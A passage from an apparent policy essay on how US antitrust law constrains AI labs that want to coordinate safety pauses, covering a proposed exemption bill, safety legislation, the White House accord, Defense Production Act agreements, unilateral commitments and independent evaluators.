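The Justice Department's power to stop a delay is also narrow. Once the labs had proved their purpose, the department could get an injunction only by showing that the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Harm to customers would not be enough. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay, so the labs could pause for two years while still charging for old models.

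Just Security, whose contributors advised the sponsors, considers abuse "highly unlikely". That seems fair for shared information but too confident for joint delays. Setting a time limit and publishing the notice after the delay ends would address much of the concern about abuse while keeping short pauses workable.

### Will it pass?

The House sent its version to the Judiciary Committee, which had investigated Climate Action 100+. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action by late August.

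The sponsors had a better chance with the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Bloomberg also reported, citing one unnamed person, that the proposal had been folded into the bill. In the official record, however, the exemption is an amendment that Schiff and Banks submitted, the U.S. Senate's *SA 6561*, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning it was available for debate but not yet adopted.

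Congress had not settled the final defence bill by 1 December. If the exemption is not in it, the sponsors will probably have to start again in January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes office. They would have some allies there, since two of them, Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety.

### A law that sets the limit itself

Congress could instead order every lab to slow down or meet a safety standard, which would leave no agreement for a state or a customer to challenge under Section 1. Labs can legally lobby for such a law together, even if it would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, when it protected railways that had campaigned for laws against the trucking industry.

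This is the strongest protection available, and it would also bind labs that refused to join a pact. But the leading proposals mostly require safety measures without limiting the pace of development:

- The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A planned revision includes audits of AI systems that help to build new ones.
- The Secure AI Development Act would set up tests for frontier models before release.
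- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's scope, and Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the other two bills. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September by promising a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI.

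A law protects companies from antitrust claims only for the conduct it requires. If it required a month of testing and the labs agreed among themselves on three, the extra two months would still be an agreement between competitors. The truck makers' agreement with California had the same weakness.

Legislation also has weaknesses. Congress may take longer to agree on a limit than labs take to build the next generation of models. Large labs could also try to shape the law to suit themselves, so the critics' fear of protecting incumbents applies here too, although laws are at least written in public.

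### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company can do all of this alone, so these promises carry little antitrust risk.

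The president's signature would not protect anything riskier. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to keep petrol prices up. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because they had not used the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. UN backing did not protect the climate alliances either.

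A government-backed agreement can gain antitrust protection if Congress has provided for it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president or an authorised agency sponsor voluntary agreements that help with national defence. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the procedure have a defence against claims under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

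A pact under Section 708 would come closer to passing the test than the accord does. But the idea that *slowing* a technology could count as helping national defence is untested, and the labs would need an administration willing to sponsor the agreement. Trump's officials have so far been suspicious of even a narrow exemption.

### Promises that each lab makes alone

Labs can also design commitments that need no exemption. A lab may slow its own models for safety reasons, publish its limit and explain the choice.

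Other labs cannot enforce a safety promise that one lab makes on its own. If the lab advertised the promise to customers and then broke it, the FTC or a state could bring a deception case, but the lab could usually avoid that by announcing a change of policy first. The lab could make its promise more credible by signing a contract with an independent foundation to pay, say, $500 million if it trained a larger model before passing its own safety tests. The contract should depend only on that lab's conduct. If every lab signed the same contract in the same week, a plaintiff would argue that they had colluded, like the toy makers who each made a deal with Toys "R" Us.

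If labs make separate promises instead of a joint pact, they mainly lose reciprocity. A lab might accept a six-month delay if its competitors also waited, but only one month if it had to stop alone. Separate promises will therefore tend to be modest where delay would erode much of a lab's lead. They are better suited to testing, security and incident reports, which slow a lab down less.

### Evaluators who keep the labs' secrets

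Outside evaluators can make promises that labs make separately easier to trust. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. Holland & Knight observe that this arrangement requires no agreement between the banks. In the legally safest version, the evaluators tell each lab only about its own models.

But then no lab knows whether the others are keeping their word. The evaluators could partly solve this by publishing a short verdict on whether each lab had followed its own policy, without revealing anything about future products. Customers and governments could use the verdicts too, which would make it easier to argue that they help competition. A competitor might abandon its own limit after seeing another lab's bad verdict, but it would be free to do that anyway.

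Evaluators also have less power than bank supervisors, who can order a bank to change its behaviour. A contracted evaluator can report a problem, but the lab could ignore the report or let the contract expire. The arrangement would be stronger if a lab had to disclose publicly when it dismissed its evaluator and explain why.

### Guidance that nobody has to join

The least risky design is published guidance with no members, which is what the Net-Zero Banking Alliance ended with. An independent institute could recommend, for example, that a developer stop training when a model shows it can break into computer networks without help. The institute could also set out what to fix before training resumes. It should write the guidance itself, because a plaintiff could attack guidance that the labs had negotiated.

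Guidance would help a lab that wanted to be careful but did not know where to set its limit, though it would not restrain a lab that preferred to keep going or reassure labs that a rival had stopped. Even with this design, a state could pass a law penalising AI companies that withheld their products, whether or not they had coordinated.
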